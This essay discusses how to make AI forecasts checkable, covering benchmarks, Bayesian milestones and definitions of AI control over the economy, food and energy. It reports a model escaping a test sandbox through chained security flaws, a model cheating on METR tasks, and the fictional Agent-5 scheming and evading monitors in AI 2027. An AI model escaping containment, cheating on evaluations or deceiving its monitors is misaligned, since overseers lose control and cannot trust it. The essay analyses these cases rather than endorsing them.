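Lunt deserves credit for putting his doubts in writing, but the first prediction on his list for the end of 2027 is "Nothing particularly scary happens", beyond the "hype-driven scariness" of 2025. In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers put the model Mythos in a restricted computer environment and told it to try to break out. According to FutureSearch, it combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. FutureSearch's writer found the year's news frightening, but Lunt could answer that the model did what its testers asked and that the rest is hype.

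Lunt also predicted that AI would still not produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had developed the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that check proofs by computer certified it a day later. On a plain reading, this counts against Lunt, but he could reply that a human directed the work or that mathematics is not science.

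Some of his other predictions are much easier to check. He expects that AI models will still reason in ordinary text and that the market for AI companions will at least double. Gary Marcus more precisely predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a fixed list by the end of 2025, so Taylor could simply mark him correct.

### Making Anthropic's prediction checkable

Outsiders can sometimes repair a vague forecast before its date arrives. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Amodei also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to turn this into something that could fail. His analysis appeared in November 2025 as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

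Greenblatt first had to work out how confident Anthropic was. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the White House, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to an essay by Amodei, who had claimed only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The document Anthropic sent to the White House also used "could". If 2027 ends without powerful AI, "we expect" will look mistaken, but "could" will still be defensible. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

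Amodei's definition was the next problem. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take weeks, and runs in millions of copies. From this Greenblatt inferred that powerful AI could do three things, almost without human help:

- carry out AI research and development at least about as fast as humans do;
- do the remote part of scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most fields;
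- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt will consider the prediction false if AI systems are obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027. The result would be unclear if a system could do one of the three, and a company might keep such a system secret for a while. The rule is also his interpretation of what Anthropic meant, and he invited corrections. But it replaces an argument about "geniuses" with one about whether AI can do particular jobs.

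Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true. To test it before 2027, he worked out what should happen along the way if Anthropic was right. He started from *AI 2027*, where an AI of roughly this ability appears in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that the real world was about four months behind the story, which put it at the story's June 2025. The remaining 27 months of the story therefore had to fit into the 17 months up to March 2027, about 60% of the time they take in the story. He thought Anthropic might accept the resulting timetable.

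| Month | Speed-up of research engineers | Work that AI can usually complete |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks that take an engineer about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
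| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research and development |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the row for March 2026, so the two views' predictions should diverge well before the final date. But measuring how much a company's engineers have sped up requires internal data, and Greenblatt admitted that the speed-up might be tricky to judge.

In April 2026 he moved part of the way towards Anthropic's view. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. AI had improved faster than he expected, especially on large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. He still thought full automation would probably take until 2029 or later.

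By December 2026 the prediction had about half a year left under Greenblatt's rule and looked likely to fail. Anthropic's own prospectus for investors, published in October, also suggested this. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Under Greenblatt's timetable, Anthropic should have been only a few months from achieving this.

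Amodei's definition includes the ability to "prove unsolved mathematical theorems", so someone who wanted to declare the prediction fulfilled could begin by citing the proof of Riemann, one of the most famous unsolved theorems. Greenblatt's three tests make this harder, because an AI can help to prove a great theorem and still be unable to run a laboratory or do most office jobs.

Forecasters can also escape a miss by restating the forecast. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the trends behind AI progress continue for "only a year or two longer". Counted from that month, this means mid-2027 to mid-2028, later than Anthropic's earlier prediction of early 2027. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had guessed that the company would either update its prediction or quietly drop it.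 In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt had similarly worried less about Amodei's aggressive predictions than about Amodei not admitting it when they failed.

### Why a number may not be enough

A numerical milestone is easy to judge as long as the measure remains valid. One forecaster in Taylor's list expected an AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so he was clearly wrong.

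*AI 2027* used the same kind of milestone when it forecast 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025. In February 2026, however, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, mostly ones that AI models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score just under 84%, below the milestone. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests can lower scores and seeing problems in training can raise them, hitting or missing 85% doesn't reliably show whether a forecaster was right about AI's coding ability.

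Sometimes the measure remains in use but its rules turn out to be incomplete. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. In June 2026 METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, while a third treatment gave 71 hours. Whether the model met a 40-hour milestone would depend entirely on that choice. If time horizons double every four months, a rate that FutureSearch cites, the roughly 25-fold gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress.

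Even a formal rule with a named judge can run into an unforeseen case. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Computers confirmed within a day that Alpöge's Claude-assisted proof was correct, but the institute had not decided whether he should receive the money. Its president explained that "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules defined the problem but left open how much of the solution has to come from a human.

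### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check the wording of a forecast with the *clairvoyance test*. A forecast passes if a clairvoyant who can see every fact about the future could tell whether it came true without asking what the forecaster meant.

The forecast about Humanity's Last Exam easily passes the clairvoyant test. For Syswerda's "nearly all productive work", the clairvoyant would have to ask what share counts, whose work is included and how to measure it. She would also have to ask how similar an event must be to count as one of FutureSearch's parallels. Claims about who controls an economy or its food and energy have the same problem, and it is worse because control is harder to observe than a test score.

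A claim can also sound exact and still fail the test. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The definition captures what matters, whether AI is worth more to the company than its engineers, but no company is likely to face that choice. Even a clairvoyant who could see everything a company does couldn't see what it would have done in a situation that never arises. The milestone would pass the test if the forecaster named three companies and agreed to count their heads of engineering's answers when asked, on a set date, which they would rather give up.

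Lunt's "Nothing particularly scary happens" needs a threshold, and he could borrow one from Brundage. The new claim might be that before 2028 no AI system causes an incident with at least $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths, as judged by a referee both sides accept. This passes, or nearly passes, but it covers less than Lunt meant. Mythos could break out of a dozen test environments without affecting the result. If Lunt thinks such escapes should count against him, he has to add them to the claim before they happen.

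## Defining AI control of the economy, food and energy so that it can be checked

"By 2035 AI controls the food supply" fails the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see every farm and supermarket in 2035 would still have to ask what "controls" means. Scenarios use the word for four different things:

- *Capability*: AI could do the work if people let it.
- *Use*: people have AI do the work.
- *Decision*: AI chooses what happens, and its choice takes effect unless someone steps in.
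- *Irreversibility*: people can no longer take the work or the decisions back.

The control room of an electricity grid, for example, has to match supply to demand at every moment. If an AI can do this well in a simulator, it has the capability. If the control room has it forecast tomorrow's demand, people are using it. It makes the decisions once it can start and stop power plants without waiting for approval. The handover is irreversible if nobody can run the grid without the AI and nobody could learn to, or if the AI could stop anyone who tried.

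Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society, and decades may separate each stage from the next. They cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Different framings of the same question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, so wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 69 years.

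People can also depend completely on something that makes no decisions. Modern farms cannot run without diesel, for example, but diesel does not control the food supply. A claim of AI takeover therefore requires both that AI makes the decisions and that people cannot take back control of them.

### Why counting human signatures doesn't work

Checking whether a person has to approve each decision is the simplest way to find out who decides, but it would give the wrong answer in the world of *AI 2027*. By mid-2028, officials there approve almost everything that Agent-5 recommends, and the other AI models that are supposed to monitor it no longer do so effectively. An auditor would still find a human signature on every major decision. The approvals might even continue after humans are gone, because the story ends with bioengineered, human-like creatures who sit in offices "excitedly approving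 of everything".

The approval rate is not a much better measure of control. An official who accepts 99% of an AI's recommendations may be approving them without scrutiny, or may be getting excellent advice. The two cases differ only when a recommendation is bad or when the official refuses one, so auditors would have to create those situations. They could mix bad recommendations in with the real ones and count how many the official catches. They could also have the official refuse a few good ones at random, then check whether the refusal holds or the AI gets the same result another way.

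Such tests are more likely to expose careless people than deceptive AIs. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when extremely sure that nobody will catch it, so it would probably let a few harmless refusals stand. A good result would show that officials are paying attention, but not that they could overrule the AI on something important to its goals.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

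In AI 2027, an AI schemes to gain power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI schemes and no model is suddenly much better than the last. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper argues that the larger reason is that economies and governments can't function without human work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative.

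In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to workers. People can buy what they want mainly because their work is worth something to others. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the money, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it more likely that AI will take them.

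Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and can listen less to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. If AI also runs its police and army, no human soldiers will be there to refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture could also change once AIs produce most of what people read and watch and act as companions to many of them.

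These systems may not correct one another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

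The argument doesn't include dates, but some people with similar views have supplied them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 40% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. If anyone is alive in 2051, the extinction will not have happened by then, but nobody can check whether humanity has ceded control until someone says what that would look like.

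### Objections to the argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that all of them would lose power, because someone will still own the companies, land and computers. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to these human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax the rest. The result would be extreme inequality among humans. The notes make the same argument about politics, where a few dozen people lead the main governments and AI companies, and it is hard to see how they would all lose power if their AIs tell them the truth. The notes include a guess that a future in which humans solve AI alignment but all lose power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned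 AI.

Defenders of the paper can reply that formal owners often don't hold the real power. The British tax authority still collects customs duties in the king's name, though he no longer sets the rates or spends the money. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to people at the time.

Part of this dispute is about whose control counts. If a hundred executives can still redirect every AI in the world and nobody else can, humans as a group have kept control even though almost every individual has lost it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that a single score doesn't show how influence is shared among people. A milestone about "human control" therefore needs to specify which humans must have that control.

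The notes also argue that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI may be good for people and may even increase their effective control, since it could get them more of what they want. If that is right, a high share of AI decisions is a warning sign only when people can't reverse the arrangement. The notes add that gradual problems leave time to respond, whereas a coup does not. But people would have to notice the problems in time, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will, because the early stages may look like prosperity. The notes' attempt at the most plausible version of the argument, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and a public that no longer minds AIs pursuing their own aims, turned out more convincing than expected.

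In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in them slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects AI to provoke large social conflicts, which could slow its spread or change its direction. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They think that people who resist will lose out to people who don't, and that an AI-run police force could stop unrest before it starts. But Jedlička is right that a trend can reverse. The figures should therefore include companies and farms that go back to human work as well as those that hand work over to AI.

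### What the existing figures measure

Besides labour's share of income, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AIs spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. They say these measures still need to be developed, and they don't specify the level at which human influence would be in serious trouble.

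*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures something related by analysing a large number of real conversations with AI assistants. It reports that some users ask for complete scripts for personal decisions and appear to follow them word for word, and that others treat the AI as an authority. Conversations with the potential to disempower the user became more common over time in one set of feedback data, though the cause is uncertain. These findings are about individuals, so they don't show whether a country could still run its power grid by hand.

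*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture an economy in which AIs and robots act on their own. It combines corporate investment in AI ($252.3 billion in 2024) with firms' adoption of AI, the number of industrial robots, data centres' electricity use and labour-market projections. Combining indicators is sensible, but none of these five shows who makes decisions.

Official American data on firms measure AI use. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. A forecast that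 "30% of American business" would use AI by then was right if firms are weighted this way and wrong if each firm counts equally.

The survey question has also changed. Until November 2025, it covered firms' use of AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Since then it has covered use in "any of its business functions", which also includes uses such as marketing and accounting. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that 18% of firms would use AI a year later may have been right only because the question got broader. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* therefore leaves out the older answers instead of joining the two series. Under either wording, a shop that drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as one whose AI sets every price.

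A fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 30% would be strong evidence that the economy needs human work less, which is a central step in the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but it would not show that people had lost control. If the other 70% went to human shareholders who could still dismiss the management, power would have moved to those shareholders, as critics of the argument say. A separate figure for income that no person can direct would help to distinguish these cases, which is one reason to measure AI's share of GDP separately from capital's.

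The business survey is least useful for food. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* breaks down the national answers by industry and finds that agriculture, transport and construction lag behind information and finance in AI use. But Poleg describes the survey as covering *nonfarm* businesses with employees, so its figure for agriculture may not reflect ordinary farms. A yes or no answer about AI use in "any business function" also doesn't show whether tractors drive themselves or software orders the seed, and the same limitation applies to power companies.

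### Indicators for the three systems

Claims about control need figures for particular activities. The table suggests some.

| System | Use | Decision | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of firms' work that AI does | Share of large companies' spending that AI commits without a person reviewing it | Managers run the company on their own plan for a month |
| Food | Share of cropland that driverless machines plant and harvest | Share of orders for seed, fertiliser and wholesale food that AI places on its own | Farms and wholesalers work for two weeks with the AI off |
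| Energy | Share of control rooms and power plants that use AI | Share of instructions to power plants that take effect without an operator's approval | Operators run the grid, and restart it after a blackout, without AI |

Before publishing a milestone of this kind, a forecaster should pick a definition of "AI" and work out how much of the milestone is already true. Grid operators have long used optimisation programs to choose the cheapest set of power plants that can meet demand. If "AI" includes all such software, the energy milestone may already be partly true. If it includes only systems that learn from data, which is also a reasonable definition, a grid could cross the threshold by switching to a new program, without any change in what the operators do.

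"Control of energy" can also mean deciding who gets the electricity. In the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AIs outbid people for it. Human engineers might run every power plant and still send most of the output to data centres. Tracking the share of electricity that data centres use, and what households pay for the rest, would help detect this. A large share would not prove that AI was in charge, since the data centres might be serving human purposes.

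A drill is much better evidence of reversibility than a written plan. An attack can provide similar evidence. In December 2015 hackers cut the power in parts of western Ukraine, and the utilities' staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. Both are easy to check, and a company may get rid of both to save money without intending to give up control.

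### Rewriting "by 2035 AI controls the food supply"

A checkable version of the food claim might look like this. All the thresholds are illustrative, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Country and date | United States, 2035 |
| Activity | Growing corn, soybeans and wheat, including the purchase of seed and fertiliser |
| Decision threshold | AI decides what to plant, buy and harvest, and when, on at least 60% of the land under these crops |
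| Reversibility threshold | With the AI off for two weeks of the planting season, fewer than half of the farms that rely on it can plant 70% of their usual area |
| Data source | Inspections of 400 farms, chosen at random in proportion to their cropland, and a trial on a similar sample of farms where AI decides |
| Judge | An agricultural economist whom a supporter and a sceptic of the claim choose together before 2030 |
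| Borderline case | A farmer who approves the AI's plans on her phone |

Borderline cases could easily decide the result. By 2035, for example, many farmers might approve an AI's daily plan without reading it. Inspectors could test who is making the decisions by inserting errors into some of the plans, such as three times the right amount of fertiliser, and withdrawing them before they do any harm. The farmer counts as making the decisions if she catches at least half of the errors, and otherwise the AI does.

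With 400 farms, random sampling can move the result by about five percentage points in either direction. The judge should therefore call the result unclear if the inspectors find that AI makes the decisions on 55% to 65% of the land. A larger sample would narrow this range, but inspecting farms and compensating them for a two-week trial is expensive.

The rule also has to cover whoever supplies the AI. Suppose one company's software runs most of the farms, and its managers can change what the software does whenever they like. Under this rule, the claim of AI control should count as false because people at the company still decide, even though the farmers may have lost control. A forecaster worried about concentrated power might want a second claim about that.

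A farm that fails the trial depends on AI, but the dependence may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats a loss of influence as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring it remains. Farmers who can't plant without AI in May might buy older tractors, hire people and manage well enough the next spring. No observation in 2035 can show that they will never recover, so the forecaster has to choose how long to allow for recovery. One option is to give the same farms money and notice, then repeat the trial in 2036 and 2037. If most still fail, people have lost an ability that they could not regain in two years of trying. If the government orders the trial and cannot get anyone to carry it out, that is stronger evidence of takeover than any figure for driverless tractors.

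Suppose that in 2035 AI decides what happens on 75% of the land, but most farms get through the two weeks without it. The forecaster would be right that AI would take over the decisions, but wrong that it would control this part of the food supply. Under the original wording, she could have claimed complete success.

The new claim leaves out meat, vegetables, food factories and shops. An AI that ran every wheat farm in the country still couldn't decide who eats if people ran the warehouses. If the forecaster thinks AI will gain control through the wholesalers who supply supermarkets, she needs to write a claim about them.

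### What has to happen first in the physical world

A forecast about 2035 can fail well before then, because farming takes time to change. An AI can plan a wheat crop in seconds, but American farmers plant winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. Replacing machinery takes longer. If farmers replace 5% of their tractors each year, and every tractor they buy from January 2030 onwards can drive itself, only about 30% of tractors will be self-driving by the end of 2035. A forecast that self-driving tractors will do 60% of the work by then would depend on farmers fitting old tractors with new equipment, or on the new tractors doing much more than their share. If neither had begun by 2032, the forecast would already look doubtful.

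These earlier steps are *physical precursors*: things that have to exist before an outcome can happen, and that take a roughly known time to build or grow. Someone can work backwards from the target date to find when the first one has to start:

latest start = target date − longest chain of steps that have to follow one another

Suppose a robot factory takes 18 months to build and its grid connection takes 36 months. Both can proceed at the same time, but full production takes another six months after both are ready, so the whole project takes 36 + 6 = 42 months. If a forecast has the factory in full production by the end of 2028, the company would have to apply for the connection by mid-2025. These times are illustrative, and a company could finish sooner by using an old factory that already has power. If no such route is available and the company has not applied by mid-2025, its failure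 to apply refutes the forecast more than three years early.

Supporters of fast scenarios can answer that AI will shorten the steps. If it makes every step in this example five times faster, the chain takes a little over eight months and can start as late as April 2028. The test still works only if the forecaster states the assumed speed-up in advance, because otherwise she can raise it each time a deadline passes.

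### The robot factories of 2028

*AI 2027* does give a figure for how much faster industry grows in its special economic zones, which start in mid-2028 and produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. An appendix, which cites a small literature on rapid industrial growth by Forethought, Open Philanthropy and Epoch, compares this build-up to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. The scenario assumes that factories convert about five times faster than they did then, so a conversion that would have taken two and a half years in wartime would take six months. *AI 2027* calls this speed-up a reasonable guess under great uncertainty.

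If a robot weighs a tenth of a ton, making a million a month comes to 1.2 million tons of robots a year. *AI 2027* estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory alone can make 750,000 cars a year, or about 1.5 million tons of cars, so steel is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But robots need many more motors, gears and sensors per ton than cars do, and comparing weights doesn't show whether suppliers could make enough of those parts.

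The first million also can't come mainly from robots building more robots. According to the appendix, the human economy doubles about every 20 years, while a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in about a year, or faster while it can trade with the human one. But if robot production had doubled once a year, the zones would have had to make about 700,000 a month in mid-2028, when they were only being set up. To go from 10,000 to a million a month in six months, production has to double about every four weeks. Converted factories might manage that for a short time, because most of the buildings, power supply and workers are already there.

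The conversion would be easy to observe, because by the summer of 2028 car factories would have stopped making cars, orders for motors and gears would have jumped, and governments would have waived planning rules in the zones. If the zones were still making only 10,000 robots a month at the end of September, production would have to double every two weeks to reach a million a month by the end of December. A judge could reasonably treat the milestone as missed then, three months before the deadline.

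Before then, there is little to check. *Introducing AI 2027* says that most of the economy is automated by about 2029, but in the scenario this happens only after superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. A country where 18% of firms used AI in early 2026 is therefore little test of the scenario, because one would expect low use at that point whether or not the scenario is right. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as the supply of computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. The scenario avoids the limits on automation at first, because AI improves itself inside data centres before it needs any factories.

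For the same reason, the robots are a poor test of takeover. In the story, people have probably lost control about half a year before the zones exist. If no robot factories appear in 2028, the story's industrial timetable is wrong, but that doesn't show whether people could still switch off the AI that advises their government. The only way to find that out is to try switching it off while they still can.

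## Which milestones can tell rival views apart

Low AI use among firms in early 2026 hardly tests *AI 2027*, because believers and sceptics both expected it. To judge what a milestone shows, a reader needs to know how likely it was if one view is right and how likely it was if the rival view is right. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

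odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a view is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

### What a hit and a miss are worth

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to an explosive view of AI progress and 80% to a gradual one. A milestone has a 90% chance of happening if the explosive view is right and an 80% chance if the gradual view is. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. Her odds for the explosive view rise from 0.25 to 0.28, a probability of about 22%.

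Another milestone has a 50% chance under the explosive view and 5% under the gradual one. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds on the explosive view rise to 2.5 and her probability to about 71%. This is a *diagnostic milestone*, one that is much more likely under one view than under its rival.

| Chance if explosive view is right | Chance if gradual view is right | Belief in explosive view after a hit | After a miss | Overall chance of a hit |
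|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% | 82% |
| 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% | 14% |

The two misses lower the odds by almost the same amount. Missing the milestone that both views expected is twice as likely under the gradual view (20% against 10%), so it halves the odds. Missing the diagnostic milestone is nearly twice as likely under the gradual view (95% against 50%), so it nearly halves them. But the reader has only an 18% chance of seeing the first miss, compared with 86% for the second. Missing a milestone that both views expected is therefore unlikely, but it can teach her a lot, even if reaching that milestone would have taught her almost nothing.

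In both rows, the possible results, weighted by their chances, average out to the 20% she started with, as they always do. If she is confident that next year's news will make her believe more strongly in an explosion, she should believe in it more strongly now.

### The early milestones of AI 2027

Most of *AI 2027*'s forecasts for 2025 and 2026 resemble the first row of the table. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander described those years as a gradual improvement in AI agents, which someone could have predicted by extending existing trends. Marcus put the chance of the whole story at one in billions, but still wrote "Let's give them this one" about the forecast of unreliable agents in mid-2025.

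Sceptics' predictions can also come true without proving much. One of the scenario's writers, commenting on Lunt's *My AI predictions for 2027*, agreed with most of its predictions for the end of that year as a median case. If most of them come true, that will do little to show whether Lunt or the writer he was arguing against has the better view.

The early milestones are more useful for distinguishing *AI 2027*'s explosive view from Lunt's expectation that large language models would plateau. Suppose steady improvement through 2026 had a 90% chance under the explosive view and only 30% under the plateau view. After seeing that improvement, a reader who began with 20% for the explosive view and 80% for a plateau should raise the explosive view to about 43%. The same improvement would barely change her estimate if the alternative were that AI would keep improving without an explosion.

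The scenario's distinctive claims begin with the superhuman coder of March 2027. The story's pace is at about the 80th percentile of its writers' expectations, so they might have given this milestone a 20% chance by that date. Suppose believers in gradual progress gave it 1%, and a reader starts out 20% confident in the view behind the scenario. A hit would raise her confidence to about 83%. A miss would mean the story as written was wrong, but it would lower her confidence in the view only to about 17%, because the writers themselves mostly expected a miss. The AI Futures Project later found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which is better evidence about the dates than about what happens once AI automates research.

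Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise the assumptions behind slower forecasts if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They regard the speed-up of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But AI companies are best placed to measure it and may not want to share the figures with competitors or regulators, so it may be among the hardest milestones for outsiders to check.

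### Newman and Lifland on when the views diverge

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, notes that some observers take AI's growing part in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming. Steve Newman, one of its co-authors, wrote a 2026 essay comparing the view that AI will bring explosive change with the view that the real world will keep complicating things. He claimed that the two views' predictions do not diverge until "strong AGI" arrives, roughly, AI that can do virtually everything people can do.

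Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could distinguish the two views until then, although much of Newman's own essay tried to find some. Lifland expected plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but thought interpreting it would take care and good experiments. He worried that people would not change their minds because there might be no obviously decisive evidence. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed his sentence to say that the views do not diverge "much", though he wondered whether even that went far enough.

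The difference between "not at all" and "not much" matters because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Five such observations with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 7.6, enough to move a reader from 20% to about 65%, though none of them would look like a turning point alone. But if all five are scores on similar coding tests, the same improvement in the models probably caused them all, and together they may be worth little more than a single observation, which would move the reader only to 27%.

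The two sides also have to agree on what an observation would mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland told Newman that the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue was good evidence of AI's ability to do useful work. Newman accepted that the revenue, around $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together, was extraordinary for so young a technology. But he thought it was very low for models as capable as their test scores implied, and took this as a sign that businesses were struggling to use them. Both readings are reasonable, and once the figure is known, each side can fit it to what it already believed. If each had written down a probability for revenue of that size beforehand, a reader could have calculated a likelihood ratio.

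### What both sides agreed would count

The best-known rival to *AI 2027*, "AI as Normal Technology", appeared in the same month. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, like electricity or the internet, because people and institutions take time to adopt new technology. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

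In November 2025, the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined strong AGI as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agreed that AI will behave more or less like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. The essay also indicates how several observations should affect each side's views.

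| Observation | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade | Their view has failed or is no longer useful | They think this more likely than not |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly designing better versions of itself | Their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong | They expect rapid gains to follow |
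| AI does well on RE-Bench and HCAST, which test research engineering and software work | Weak evidence, because success on a test does not mean AI can do the job | Important evidence that automated AI research is near |
| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | They think this possible | They think this possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | They would not be very surprised | They would not be very surprised |

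Rapid progress on benchmarks up to 2028 therefore can't settle much between these two camps. Even if AI passes one test after another, that would be consistent with what defenders of the normal-technology view predicted.

Some of the agreements hide larger differences, however. Both camps say that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team agrees "only barely". Suppose the team gives a 45% chance that it arrives by then and the other camp gives 3%. If it does arrive, the likelihood ratio is 15 in favor of the team's view, and a reader who gave that view a 20% chance of being right should raise it to about 79%. If it doesn't, she should lower it to about 12%. Two camps can thus agree on which outcome is more likely and still differ enough for the outcome to be a useful test, which these two would have revealed by giving probabilities.

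The same is true of the flight. Nobody would be very surprised by unreliable AI in 2029, but the *AI 2027* team thinks such flaws will plausibly disappear within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. An assistant that could reliably handle ordinary websites by 2030 would be evidence against the normal-technology view. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. "Fairly general-purpose" would need a definition, but this is the kind of early test the workshop was looking for.

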